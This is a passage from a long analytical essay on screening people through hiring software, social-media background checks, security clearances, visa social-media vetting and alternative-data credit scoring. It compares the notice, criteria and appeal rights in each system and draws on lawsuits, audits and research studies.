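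One of Workday's arguments is quite strong. The plaintiffs' declarations describe applications to 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not, and Workday says applicants report the same outcomes from both, rejection or silence. If so, their experiences can't show what the software did. The software could still have lowered older applicants' odds, even if most applicants of every age were rejected with or without it. Detecting this would require comparing callback rates by age at employers with and without the feature, and Workday says the age data for this are missing.

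How well the plaintiffs' lawyers do their work may also affect what the case reveals. In January 2026 the judge said evidence indicated that they had been "asleep at the wheel", according to Law360. A defeat for the plaintiffs in March could therefore be due to slow discovery or the difficulty of grouping millions of applications as much as to the fairness of the product.

### Firms that read applicants' posts

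Other companies sell employers reports on what people say online, which is not the main issue in either case. Many recruiters also look for themselves. In a 2018 survey for the job site CareerBuilder, 70 percent of employers said they used social networks to research candidates. More than half of those who did had found something that led them not to hire someone.

An early seller, Social Intelligence, searched up to seven years of public material. It looked for racist remarks, references to drugs, sexually explicit material and displays of weapons, according to Jennifer Preston's New York Times article *Social Media History Becomes a New Job Hurdle* (2011). The company said it removed details such as race and religion that employers may not lawfully consider. Mat Honan, a journalist at the technology site Gizmodo, ordered a report on himself and failed because of references to drugs.

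Removing legally protected details may not remove political opinions, because federal discrimination law doesn't protect them in private employment. Opinions can also be recorded under another name, since one reader might see "intolerance" in a post about immigration where another sees ordinary argument. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2022), Maarten Sap and colleagues found this kind of disagreement among people who label text for toxicity. More conservative labelers were less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic and more likely to rate African American English as toxic. A classifier trained on such labels learns a mixture of the labelers' views.

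No one appears to have published a test of whether commercial reports treat the political left and right alike. A researcher could run one fairly simply by creating pairs of accounts that express opposite views in equally civil or equally rude language, ordering reports on both, and comparing the flags.

Background reports that people have made public suggest that screening software also handles context poorly. In January 2020 a worker posted about a report of more than 300 pages from the screening company Fama. It included tweets that the worker had merely liked and that contained a swear word. In 2018 Predictim, a short-lived service for parents hiring babysitters, scored sitters from 1 to 5 on traits such as "disrespectful" attitude. When the journalist Brian Merchant tried it for Gizmodo, his family's Black babysitter got a worse rating for disrespect than a white friend of his who swore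 frequently online. A comparison of two people can't establish racial bias, but this is a clear case of software judging character on the basis of jokes.

Even careful human readers learn little about job performance from social media. In *Social Media for Selection?* (2016), Van Iddekinge, Lanivich and colleagues asked recruiters to rate job-seeking students' Facebook profiles, and later collected supervisors' ratings of 142 of those students at work. The correlations between recruiters' and supervisors' ratings ranged from −0.13 to −0.04, so the recruiters' ratings did not usefully predict performance. The recruiters' ratings also tended to favor women and White applicants. In a later study of 266 American job seekers' Facebook pages, Zhang, Van Iddekinge and colleagues found that about a fifth revealed political views and two fifths revealed religion. A recruiter who looks for threats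 will therefore often learn things that should play no part in the decision.

There is a reasonable case for a narrower check. A school hiring a teacher has good reason to care about public threats against children. Such a threat is a past act that anyone can read and verify, and a report that reproduces the post gives the applicant something definite to answer. The Federal Trade Commission treated Social Intelligence as a consumer reporting company in 2011, which entitles the people it reports on to see their reports. A recruiter who searches privately produces no report, so in this respect the commercial product can make exclusion less quiet than a private search does.

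### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit each year, publish a summary and notify applicants in the city. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

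Audits report an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

If software advances 50 percent of White men, the group it selects most, and 30 percent of Hispanic women, the ratio for Hispanic women is 0.6. For tools that score candidates, auditors instead use the share of each group that scores above the median. The law sets no minimum ratio and doesn't require an employer to stop using a tool with a bad result.

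Few employers have published audits or notices to applicants. For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as job seekers would. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The other employers may not have broken the law, because the city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer can decide that its recruiters have enough discretion to fall outside the rules, and an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is exempt, uses no such tool or is ignoring the law. The published audits are also a poor sample, since an employer with an embarrassing ratio has a reason to decide that it is exempt.

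The city did little to resolve the uncertainty. The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the responsible city agency had received only two complaints about such tools in two years. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. Relying on complaints will uncover very little quiet exclusion, because applicants rarely know that they have anything to complain about.

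Even perfect compliance would not reveal whether a tool penalizes opinions. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 100 in each group have posted in support of a union. The software rejects all 200 union supporters and advances half of everyone else. It advances 450 men and 450 women, so the impact ratio is exactly 1 and the audit shows no disparity. The required ratios also omit age and disability, the subjects of much of the Workday case.

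Adding viewpoint to the audits would be difficult, because employers don't usually record applicants' politics, and asking about them would create a record that applicants should fear. There is also no standard list of groups to compare for a disposition such as agreeableness. Auditors could avoid both problems by submitting matched fictitious applications that differ only in a marker of viewpoint or disposition, as researchers do, but the city's law doesn't require this.

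### The defense that people make the final choice

Vendors and employers defend these systems by citing the volume of applications, the consistency of scoring and human control. No recruiter can read 25,000 applications carefully. But in *Hidden Workers* (2021), a Harvard Business School and Accenture report, 88 percent of the executives surveyed agreed that their systems screened out qualified candidates for skilled jobs because the candidates did not match the exact criteria. Scores are also not always consistent across products, since two platforms scored identical CVs differently in Privacy International's test.

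Workday's main defense is human control. The company calls itself a vendor that "made none of the decisions" at issue and says that recruiters and hiring managers at each employer decide whom to reject. Kistler and Bhaumik's complaint, by contrast, alleges that employers typically review only highly ranked candidates and often discard the rest unread. Neither company's public filings show how often each happens.

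Experiments suggest how people behave when they do read the applications. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose candidates for 16 occupations with advice from a simulated AI. Participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates when they had no advice or unbiased advice. When the advice favored one race, they followed it up to 90 percent of the time. Real managers might take more care because they are choosing future colleagues, but they also have more applications to read and less time for each.

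Fabrizio Dell'Acqua paid 181 professional recruiters to assess résumés with the help of AI. He reported in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022) that those with a better AI put in less effort, deferred to it more, and judged applications less accurately than those with a worse one. An employer therefore can't assume that buying a more accurate tool will also improve the human check on its remaining mistakes.

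Counting how often recruiters depart from a ranking can also mislead. A manager who reads only the top 20 of 400 applications and hires the person ranked 15th has overruled the software 14 times, which looks like independent judgment, but the other 380 applicants got no benefit from it. It would be more useful to measure what share of low-ranked applications anyone opens, and how long they stay open. Hiring platforms could easily log this, but neither Local Law 144 nor the published rulings in the Workday case require anyone to disclose it.

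## Security clearances and visas: screening for loyalty

Private employers in the United States can usually reject an applicant without explaining why. The federal government openly screens people for loyalty before granting a security clearance, which is permission to see classified information, but it owes them more of an explanation than a private employer does if it refuses. When it refuses a foreigner a visa, it may explain almost nothing. Clearance and visa officials both ask whether a person is a danger to the country, so comparing the two systems gives a fair idea of what makes exclusion quiet.

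### How officials decide on a clearance

An applicant for a security clearance fills in a long questionnaire on subjects including past addresses, foreign contacts, debts and drug use. Investigators check her answers against records and interview people who know her. An adjudicator then applies the thirteen guidelines in the *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), which the Director of National Intelligence issued as Security Executive Agent and which all executive agencies use. Only the first guideline is directly about allegiance to the United States, and most of the others concern matters that leave records, such as debts, crimes, drug use and foreign property.

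Each guideline lists facts that raise a concern and facts that can offset it. The Security Executive Agent concedes that there is "no positive test" for allegiance, only negative indicators. These include advocating sabotage, espionage or terrorism, and "association or sympathy" with people who commit such acts. An applicant can answer that she didn't know about a group's unlawful aims and left when she learned of them, that she was involved only briefly out of curiosity or academic interest, or that it happened long ago.

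The word "sympathy" in the current allegiance guideline is almost as vague as the "sympathetic association" of the post-1947 loyalty boards. The guideline is narrower mainly because it ties sympathy to violent or unlawful acts instead of a list of organizations. It also seems to matter little in practice. A lawyer whose office represents hundreds of clearance holders and applicants a year wrote on ClearanceJobs that the guideline had come up only once. This is one lawyer's caseload, but it suggests that the government mostly judges loyalty indirectly, through verifiable conduct.

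Under the guidelines' "whole-person concept", the adjudicator weighs favorable and unfavorable information together rather than adding up points. This includes how serious and recent the conduct was, the applicant's age and motive at the time, and whether the applicant has changed. The adjudicator can also grant approval with a warning or conditions. Two careful adjudicators could reach different results, so applicants can't calculate in advance whether they will pass, but they can read in the guidelines what counts against them and what would help.

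The rules strongly favor refusal because adjudicators must resolve any doubt in favor of national security. Spies are rare, so a rule like this will turn away many loyal people for each disloyal one it stops. The guidelines limit one source of false alarms by barring agencies from acting against someone solely because of an examiner's reading of a polygraph chart. This is consistent with the National Research Council's advice about failed tests.

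### Written reasons and a chance to reply

Executive Order 12968, which President Clinton signed in 1995, sets the minimum procedure for refusing a security clearance. The agency must explain its decision in writing, in as much detail as national security permits. The applicant can ask for the documents behind the decision, hire a lawyer at their own expense, reply in writing, appear in person and appeal to a panel of at least three people, two of them from outside the security field.

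The Department of Defense's *Defense Industrial Personnel Security Clearance Review Program* (1992) gives employees of defense contractors a fuller process. They receive a statement of reasons, answer each allegation, and can ask for a hearing before an administrative judge, where they may cross-examine witnesses. If the statement alleges that an engineer owes a hospital $30,000, she can produce a repayment agreement or show that the debt belongs to another woman with the same name. The department publishes hearing decisions with the names removed, so her lawyer can look up how the judges treated similar debts.

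These rights have limits. Agencies can still withhold evidence to protect secrets, so someone could, like Dorothy Bailey, have to answer accusers she can't identify. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that nobody has a right to a clearance, and judges rarely review the merits of a refusal. But the person still learns that she was refused and roughly why, so she can't easily mistake the refusal for bad luck.

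### Automated checks on people who already have clearances

The government used to reinvestigate clearance holders every five or ten years. It now relies on continuous vetting, in which computers repeatedly check records for as long as a person holds a clearance. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which runs the largest such service, checks criminal, terrorism and financial databases, credit reports, foreign travel and public records. In February 2026, DCSA began enrolling more contractors in an FBI service that reports new arrests of people whose fingerprints are on file (DCSA, *DCSA expands Rap Back enrollment to wider industry population*, 2026).

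The software can raise an alert over a new arrest, a bankruptcy or a suspicious bank transaction. An analyst then checks whether the record belongs to the right person and whether that person has already reported it. If the matter looks serious, an investigator gathers more facts and an adjudicator applies the same thirteen guidelines as before.

Officials told Defense One (2025) that about four million clearance holders were enrolled. According to *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*, a job-board guide to the reforms, the checks produced about 1.13 new actionable alerts per hundred people in the last quarter of 2025. For four million people, that is roughly 45,000 alerts a quarter, so most people go years without one. But the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) shows that the backlog of alerts needing further investigation tripled in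 one quarter, from 9,000 to 27,000.

Other agencies' figures are hard to compare with these. *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026) reported that the Department of Homeland Security handled more than 500,000 alerts in a quarter, with an average review time of 13 days. The department rated 92 percent of them low risk and 2 percent high risk. The alerts outnumber the department's employees, so it is evidently counting something broader than DCSA does.

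None of these figures is an error rate. The Performance Accountability Council calls information "actionable" if the government didn't already have it, so the figures don't show how many alerts concerned the wrong person or came to nothing. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, has reported that even data on how long clearances take and whether agencies accept each other's clearances are not reliable enough for proper oversight. In January 2026 a software release wrongly showed some people as no longer enrolled, according to a notice in the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency's *Industry DISS Automated Provisioning Initiative*.

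An alert can also harm someone before any decision about their clearance. A contractor's security director told a government advisory committee in September 2026 that unresolved alerts had kept some employees from moving to new positions or programs, Jamison reported. The clearance system has an appeals process, but the right to written reasons begins only when an agency proposes to deny or revoke a clearance, and these employees haven't reached that stage. Someone whose transfer falls through may be told only that the other program found a different candidate.

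### Scoring employees as insider threats

Agencies also watch what cleared employees do at work. After an Army analyst, Chelsea Manning, gave classified files to WikiLeaks, President Obama ordered agencies in 2011 to set up insider-threat programs, and standards issued the next year required them to monitor activity on classified networks. Commercial software for this work compares each person's behavior with her own past behavior and with that of colleagues. In the simplest version, the software scores today's activity *x* against the person's average *μ* and standard deviation *σ*:

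*z* = (*x* − *μ*) / *σ*

If an analyst prints an average of 10 pages a day, with a standard deviation of 5, and prints 60 today, her score is 10, which is extremely unusual. She might be stealing documents, but she might equally have joined a new project or be preparing for a trial. Products usually combine many such measures, including login times, downloads and emails, into one risk score.

Real cases are too rare to test these programs well, so researchers often use simulated companies. One widely used dataset from Carnegie Mellon University has 70 malicious insiders among 1,000 employees. If a detector catches 80 percent of them and wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else, about 55 percent of the people it flags are malicious insiders. In the earlier screening example, which had the same error rates but only one disloyal employee per 1,000, the figure was 1.6 percent.

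Some researchers have tried to include employees' attitudes in the score. In the early 2010s, Frank Greitzer and colleagues at a US national laboratory modeled warning signs such as disgruntlement and disregard for authority, and checked the model against the judgments of human resources staff. Such a check can show that a model reproduces staff judgments, but not that it can find spies. A whistleblower may also look disgruntled. Federal policy forbids agencies from using clearances to retaliate against whistleblowers, but an employee can't easily invoke that protection against a score she doesn't know about. If the score leads only to closer monitoring or the loss of an assignment, nobody has to send her a statement of reasons.

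The rules on social media are more protective. A 2016 directive on personnel vetting lets investigators read public posts by people who have consented to a background check. Investigators may not ask for passwords, log in to private accounts or otherwise get around privacy settings.

### Visa applicants must open their profiles

The government has told many visa applicants to remove the privacy settings on their social media. State Department guidance of June 18, 2025, as summarized in the University of Washington's *Screening and Vetting for Visa Applicants*, told consular officers to review foreign students' social media, search results and press coverage. The department added skilled workers on H-1B visas in December 2025. On March 30, 2026, it extended the review to groups including fiancés, religious workers and people applying for visas for victims of trafficking and other crimes, according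 to a department notice. On October 1, 2026, it added foreign journalists, Canadian and Mexican professionals, and those professionals' dependents, and told them all to set every social media profile to "public" or "open", according to its *Announcement of Expanded Screening and Vetting for Visa Applicants* (2026). A separate proposal would screen the social media of travelers who don't need visas. Its comment period closed in February 2026, according to AIP's *Enhanced visa vetting*.

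The announcement of the October expansion did not explain how officers would judge posts or which ones could affect a decision, as IANS's *US expands social media checks for visas* (2026) pointed out, but other official statements give some idea. Lewis's *US to vet social media of foreign journalists applying for visas* (2026) reports that the immigration service has said it will look for antisemitic content and "anti-Americanism", and that the State Department said in October 2025 it had revoked six people's visas over comments on the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk.

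A State Department cable of December 2, 2025, told officers to search the résumés or LinkedIn profiles of H-1B applicants and their families for work in areas such as fact-checking, content moderation and online safety, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Dept. of State announces expanded screening*. An officer who found that an applicant had been responsible for "censorship" of protected expression in the United States was to pursue a finding of ineligibility. Officers are therefore using a job as a proxy for hostility to free speech. Content moderation also includes removing child abuse images from a social network, and an applicant who did that work could come under suspicion if the officer didn't understand the difference.

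The government argues that a visa is "a privilege granted at the government's discretion" (quoted by IANS) and that every visa decision is a national security decision. This argument has some merit, because visa officers have much less information than a clearance investigator, who can interview an applicant's neighbors and former bosses. Hardly anyone thinks a country must ignore a public threat of violence, either.

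Security clearances are a privilege, as visas are, but the government still gives reasons for refusing them. The security benefit of screening social media is uncertain. The Homeland Security Department's inspector general found in 2017 that the department's pilot programs for this screening lacked criteria for measuring whether they worked. Dangerous applicants are rarer than problem employees, and the ones most worth catching have the strongest reasons to delete their posts or use another name.

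### From a website to a deportation order

Court cases have revealed much more about how the government picked out foreigners already in the country. Judge William Young made detailed findings in September 2025 after a nine-day trial in *AAUP v. Rubio*, brought by two associations of academics. The government later accepted those findings as facts in *Stanford Daily Publishing Corporation v. Rubio* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which recounts them at length.

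In March 2025 a Homeland Security intelligence office set up a "Tiger Team" to review about 5,000 names. At least 75 percent of the leads came from Canary Mission, an anonymously run website that profiles students and professors it accuses of promoting hatred of the United States, Israel and Jews. The analysts wrote reports on about 200 people. A security official, Andre Watson, approved every referral that reached him and sent it to the State Department, where officials decided whether to revoke a visa or order someone's removal. This account of the referrals comes from the American Association of University Professors' *Plaintiffs-Appellees'/Cross-Appellants' Principal and Response Brief* (2026), which is one side's argument but cites the trial record throughout.

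According to the brief, analysts copied unverified claims from the website into their reports, and the referral letters then repeated those claims as true. John Armstrong, the senior State Department official who recommended or approved many of the decisions, had received no guidance on what counted as antisemitism and thought there was a "common understanding" of it. The department's own website had a definition, under which ordinary criticism of Israel was not antisemitic. Armstrong testified that calling Israel an "apartheid state" could be a ground for deportation.

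Rümeysa Öztürk, a doctoral student at Tufts University, had co-written an opinion article criticizing her university's response to student resolutions on Israel. According to the memo recommending that Armstrong revoke her visa, Homeland Security had given no evidence that she had engaged in antisemitic activity or publicly supported terrorism. Armstrong wrote "actions, not words" in the margin and approved the revocation.

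Several people reviewed each of these cases, and some had the authority to stop it, but Judge Young called the process "essentially frictionless" and saw almost no evidence that anyone had seriously questioned whether political speech could count as support for terrorism. Without a definition of such support, a reviewer has little basis for disputing the file. The clearance guidelines at least require an adjudicator to look for facts in the person's favor.

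### What is known about AI in visa vetting

In March 2025 Axios, citing senior State Department officials, reported that the department was starting a program called "Catch and Revoke", which would use AI to review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders. Trial exhibits have since confirmed the program's name and aim. The American Association of University Professors quotes guidance stating that, under "Catch-And-Revoke", the department "instantly" revokes the visas of students it finds to have supported terrorists. The evidence that the program used AI is weaker. People did the work that officials described at trial, from the website to the margin note, and Armstrong's testimony about his own judgment would be just as troubling if a model had sorted the names first.

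The best-documented automation was simple database matching. Watson testified in another case in April 2025 that officials had run the names of about 1.3 million foreign students through an FBI crime database and found about 6,400 matches. The government then canceled thousands of students' records in the system that tracks their legal status, in some cases over charges that a court had dismissed. Many students learned of this from their universities. After dozens of lawsuits, the government restored the records.

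Accounts of wider AI use are mostly secondhand. *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged—and It Will Chill Social Progress*, an essay on Schneier on Security, cites a report that Homeland Security is rapidly expanding AI-based monitoring of immigrants, journalists and protesters, including their social media. That is plausible, since consulates now have far more profiles to read, but it doesn't establish that a model has decided anyone's visa application. Applicants have no way to find out whether a model decided theirs.

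### What the courts have decided

Judge Young held that the government had a policy of arresting, detaining and deporting noncitizens over pro-Palestinian speech, and that it meant to frighten others into silence. He ruled that this violated the First Amendment because it was viewpoint discrimination, or penalizing speech for the opinion it expresses. In January 2026 he declared the policy unlawful and set it aside. He also ordered special protection for the associations' members, but the appeals court has suspended it. The government filed its latest brief on October 29, and the case has no argument date yet, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *American Association of University Professors v. Rubio*.

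In the Stanford case, Judge Noël Wise went further on August 28, 2026, and ruled on the statutes themselves. One lets the Secretary of State make a noncitizen deportable for lawful speech if he personally decides that the person's presence compromises a compelling foreign policy interest. The other lets him revoke a visa "at any time, in his discretion", which Armstrong agreed in testimony meant for any reason. Judge Wise held both unconstitutional when the government applies them to protected speech. The remedy was a declaratory judgment, a formal finding about the law (Student Press Law Center, *Stanford Daily wins suit against targeting of international student speech*, 2026).

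A third case concerns a policy against foreigners whom the government accuses of helping to censor Americans. On July 14, 2026, a judge in Washington, D.C., suspended the policy while the case continues. According to internetcases' summary of the ruling, the policy legitimately targets foreign officials who use state power to censor, but it also reaches private researchers and advocates because they favor content moderation. The government had argued that the researchers' coalition suffered no injury, according to Law360's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio et al* (2026).

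The government has also had successes. In January 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that a trial judge had no jurisdiction over the challenge by Mahmoud Khalil, a leader of the protests at Columbia University, because Khalil had to go through the immigration courts first. In *AAUP v. Rubio*, government lawyers call the professors' fears subjective and unreasonable.

These rulings mainly protect people already in the United States. The Supreme Court has long given the government much more freedom to refuse people abroad, and under *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972) judges generally accept any reason that looks legitimate on its face. A student in Lagos who loses a visa because of a post therefore gets little help from these rulings, even if she could prove that the post was the reason.

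### Do people say less when they expect officials to read it?

The agreed facts in the Stanford case are unusually good evidence that some people censor themselves. Noncitizen members of the student newspaper quit, withheld articles, refused assignments and asked editors to take down old work, and the government agreed that they did so for fear of immigration consequences. One plaintiff, a former student known as Jane Doe whom Canary Mission had profiled, deleted her main social media account and stopped attending protests. Her only remaining public expression of support for Palestinians was a pair of watermelon earrings, which she could easily take off.

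The cause is hardly in dispute for these people. But lawyers choose plaintiffs who have suffered, and the agreed facts refer to "many" writers without giving a number or a total. The students had also seen videos and news reports of arrests, so they were not reacting only to the thought that an official might read their posts.

Broader studies began after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. PEN America, a writers' organization, surveyed its members that autumn and received 528 responses. Sixteen percent had avoided writing or speaking on a topic because of surveillance, and 28 percent had cut back on or avoided social media. Members who were worried were probably more likely to answer, and people aren't always right about why they changed their behavior.

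Usage data avoid both problems. In 2016 Jon Penney compared monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related topics before and after June 2013, and found a drop of about 20 percent that less sensitive articles didn't share. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker asked people to rate how likely each of a set of search terms was to get them into trouble with the government, then studied Google searches for those terms in the United States and its main trading partners. Searches for terms rated riskier fell. The timing supports a causal claim, but the Boston Marathon bombing two months earlier could also have contributed, since interest in terrorism may have been unusually high and about to fall. People are also arguably less willing to give up reading than speaking, because nobody else sees what they read.

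In an experiment, Elizabeth Stoycheff showed 255 people a fictional Facebook post about American airstrikes and reminded a random group of them that the government might be monitoring them. The reminder made some people less willing to share an opinion they thought unpopular, mainly those who considered such surveillance justified. Because of the random assignment, this experiment provides the cleanest causal evidence, but it measured what people said they would do after a single reminder.

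Together the studies are good evidence that some people say less when they expect to be read, but they don't reliably estimate how many. They also don't show how much of the effect comes from unclear rules. Schneier on Security lists uncertainty as one of the factors that strengthen the effect, and Armstrong's testimony suggests this is because a student can't know how to meet a standard that the official himself never received.

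### Which features make exclusion less quiet

| | Security clearance | Visa |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Written reasons, as detailed as secrecy allows | Often a standard letter; for refusals on security grounds, the law doesn't require officials to name even the provision |
| Criteria | Thirteen published guidelines, with facts that can offset a concern | Grounds set by statute, but no published standard for judging posts |
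| Evidence | The person can ask for the documents, except what must stay secret | The applicant has no general right to see what the officer relied on |
| Appeal | Written reply, personal appearance and a panel or judge | Usually only a new application; courts rarely review refusals of people abroad |

Written reasons probably protect applicants the most, since the other protections depend on them. Published criteria are the next most useful, because applicants then know which facts would help and reviewers have a standard to check the file against. The officials in Öztürk's case had no such standard. An appeal helps less than it seems to if the evidence stays secret, as Bailey found.

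The government could not hold a clearance hearing for every visa applicant. It issues around ten million temporary visas a year, and even the fastest 90 percent of high-level clearance investigations take an average of about 60 days, according to the Performance Accountability Council. But the government could still tell an applicant which post counted against her and give her two weeks to answer. She could then point out, for example, that the account belonged to somebody else with the same name. Officials might fairly object that this would teach dangerous people what to hide if the evidence came from an informant or an intercepted message. The objection is much weaker for a post that the applicant wrote herself and that the government required her to make public.

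## Credit scores and social credit: from repayment to trustworthiness

Credit is the best-tested case of judging people by a score, because a lender can at least check its scores against the repayments of the people it accepts. An officer who refuses a visa because of an online post never finds out whether the applicant would have done any harm. Borrowers also have unusually strong rights. In the United States, a lender that turns someone down must give its main reasons, and the applicant can see and dispute her file at the credit bureau, the company that collects records of debts and payments.

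According to Mwesigwa, Jackson and Csikszentmihalyi (2026), in *Risk, Data, Alignment*, early credit scoring in the late 1800s sorted borrowers by moral character as well as by finances. Creditworthiness became a statistical estimate only in the 1950s, once lenders had standardized, computerized records. Credit files are now becoming broader again as they include behavioral data.

### Predicting default from a website visit

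Berg, Burg and colleagues (2018), in *On the Rise of FinTechs*, studied 270,399 purchases from a German online furniture shop between October 2015 and December 2016. The shop sends the goods first and gives the customer 14 days to pay, so each sale is a small loan. If the customer hasn't paid after three reminders, the shop passes the claim to a collection agency, and the researchers counted this as a default. The shop also had a credit bureau's score for 254,808 of the purchases.

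The researchers compared that score with ten pieces of information that any website can record, such as the customer's device, email provider and time of purchase. The table gives default rates for customers who had a bureau score.

| Customers | Share who defaulted |
|---|---|
| All | 0.94% |
| Ordered from a desktop computer | 0.74% |
| Ordered from a mobile phone | 2.14% |
| Ordered at night | 1.97% |
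| Email from T-Online, a premium German provider | 0.51% |
| Email from Yahoo | 1.96% |
| Android device and Yahoo email | 4.30% |
| Made a mistake typing their email address | 5.09% |

Given one random defaulter and one random payer, a model that used only these traces identified the defaulter 69.6 percent of the time, compared with 68.3 percent for the bureau score alone and 73.6 percent for the two together. The traces worked about as well for the 15,591 purchases by people with no bureau score, at 68.3 percent when the researchers tested the model on data not used to train it. Berg and colleagues add in the version published in 2020 that using the traces reduced default rates.

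Some of the reasons are easy to guess. Owning an Apple device is one of the best single predictors of a high income, and ordering furniture at two in the morning may go with poor self-control. Between 10 and 15 percent of the defaults were fraud, and fraudsters often create email addresses in numbered series. Customers who mistype their email address may default more often because they don't get the first reminder, which the shop sends only by email.

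Even the worst group in the table mostly paid. For each customer who mistyped an email address and defaulted, about 19 made the same mistake and paid. Turning down such people can still make business sense. Suppose a sale earns the shop *m* if the customer pays and costs it *L* if she doesn't, and let *p* be her chance of defaulting. Offering her credit is worthwhile as long as

(1 − *p*)*m* > *pL*, which means *p* < *m* / (*m* + *L*)

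The shop refuses credit to anyone whose predicted chance of default is above 10 percent, which is the right threshold if a default costs nine times what a good sale earns. If the predictions are right, about nine in ten of the people refused just above that threshold would have paid.

A score can therefore be useful to a lender even if it is much less accurate than the polygraph, which reaches 86 percent in laboratory studies. The shop only has to be right on average, and it doesn't need to believe anything about a customer's character. Being refused credit is also a mild consequence, because the customer can pay in advance and still get her sofa.

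The study covers small, short-term loans at one furniture shop, which had already screened out the riskiest customers. To see whether the traces predict anything broader, Berg and colleagues looked at returning customers. When the traces had predicted a default rate one percentage point higher than the bureau score did, the customer's bureau score (on a scale of 0 to 100) later fell by about 0.75 points, or 0.28 after controlling for the starting score. This is decent evidence that the traces predict more than repayment to this shop.

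### Lending on behavioral data now

Most lenders that look beyond credit files still rely mainly on financial data. *Cracking the Credit Code* (Singhal and ElShazly, 2026) mapped 448 firms that score borrowers with unconventional data. About 82 percent mentioned transactions, such as mobile payments or bank statements, 20 percent mentioned phone data, such as calling patterns and installed apps, and only 1.6 percent mentioned social media. These figures come from the firms' public disclosures and may undercount the use of social media, which firms have little reason to advertise.

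Some lenders look well beyond repayment records. Eshandi, a lender in Zambia, treats school fee payments as a good sign and frequent betting as a bad one. It also considers how long a customer has had her SIM card. Vexi, a Mexican credit card company, counts how often applicants press backspace while entering their income. Sub-K, in India, is testing software that estimates repayment risk from recorded conversations, partly from the borrower's emotional tone.

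During nine months of fieldwork in 2025, startups in Kenya told Mwesigwa and colleagues that the best source of data on a borrower is their text messages. Mobile-money services send a text after every payment, so an app with permission to read messages can reconstruct a person's accounts. One chief executive said her company's profiles show what loans customers have, whether they gamble and where they eat. A bank's product manager described apps that, with permission, "snoop through your phone".

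American regulators prefer a narrower approach. The Federal Reserve's *Alternative Data* (2025) favors cash-flow data, meaning records of money entering and leaving a bank account, over traces such as phone type, location or posts. In a complex model, such traces may predict repayment even though they have "no obvious nexus to creditworthiness". The article also warns that many of the newer models have not been through a full business cycle, so nobody knows how they will perform in a recession. Lenders are adopting new models anyway. According to PYMNTS's *Affirm Rebuilds Underwriting to Approve Borrowers a Credit Score Can’t See* (2026), the American lender Affirm now uses a checkout model that approves some people its earlier models declined, including people with no score from FICO, the standard American scoring company.

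### Who gains and who loses

The case for using these data is strong for people whom the old system can't score. About 32 million American adults have no credit score, according to the Federal Reserve, because they have no credit history or too little of one. Most of them have done nothing wrong, but many banks treat the missing score as a reason to refuse them.

In *Who Benefits from Alternative Data for Credit Scoring?*, Lee, Yang and Anderson (2026) combined supermarket loyalty-card data, credit card repayments and official financial records in Peru, and simulated decisions on credit card applications. Adding the shopping data raised the approval rate for people without a credit history from 16 percent to between 31 and 48 percent. For people with a history, the rate stayed at about 88 percent. Some of them could still have lost approval, because the rate stays the same if as many others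 gain it.

A 2012 study by Turner and colleagues, which Singhal and ElShazly cite, counted both the people whose credit standing improved and those whose standing worsened when alternative data was added. Among people with thin files, 64 percent moved to a better standing and 1 percent to a worse one. Among people who already had scores, 25 percent moved to a lower-risk tier and 6 percent to a higher-risk one. The study can't show whether those 6 percent deserved the higher-risk rating.

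People who get a loan also don't always benefit from it. Mwesigwa and colleagues report that annualized interest on digital loans in Kenya can exceed 100 percent and that default rates have reached 40 percent. By 2020 the country's credit bureaus had negative listings for more than 2.6 million people. About 15 percent of them, almost 400,000 people, owed less than two dollars.

Proxies are another problem. Owning an Android phone is partly a proxy for low income, and a model that isn't given an applicant's sex can still infer it from other data. Lee and Yang (2024) point out that women in many countries have less access to credit than men despite evidence that they repay better, possibly because lenders have less data on them. New data could close that gap, and at Eshandi women score slightly higher than men. But new data could also widen the gap where women share a phone, because the lender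 then scores two people's combined habits.

Harmless habits may also affect a credit score. In an interview with Blumberg for Rice University's business school, Jung Youn Lee, one of the researchers on the Peruvian study, said that people who buy sale items or healthy food tend to be better borrowers. That may well be true on average, but a nurse who shops at one in the morning after a late shift, or a father who buys frozen pizza, has no idea that a lender might care. Berg and colleagues worry that people who do find out will change their behavior to get a better score and become afraid to express their personality online. They mention a lender whose model rejects applicants who write a lot about their souls on Facebook.

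Lenders seem able to get much of the benefit without using data such as a borrower's email provider. In a July 2025 study of American lending, the research group FinRegLab found that a machine learning model using bureau and cash-flow data predicted best for every subgroup and led to the most approvals overall. Cash-flow data also give borrowers more useful ways to improve their scores. A borrower who learns that her overdrafts count against her can try to avoid them, which should make her a safer borrower, whereas replacing a Yahoo address that counts against her would not change her finances.

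### Zhima Credit: a private score for trust

Ant Group, the payments company affiliated with the Chinese retailer Alibaba, extended scoring well beyond loans. In January 2015 it launched Zhima Credit, often called Sesame Credit in English, inside its payment app, Alipay. Users who opt in get a score between 350 and 950. Ant did not publish the formula, but it named five factors: credit history, ability to meet obligations, personal details, behavior and preferences, and social connections.

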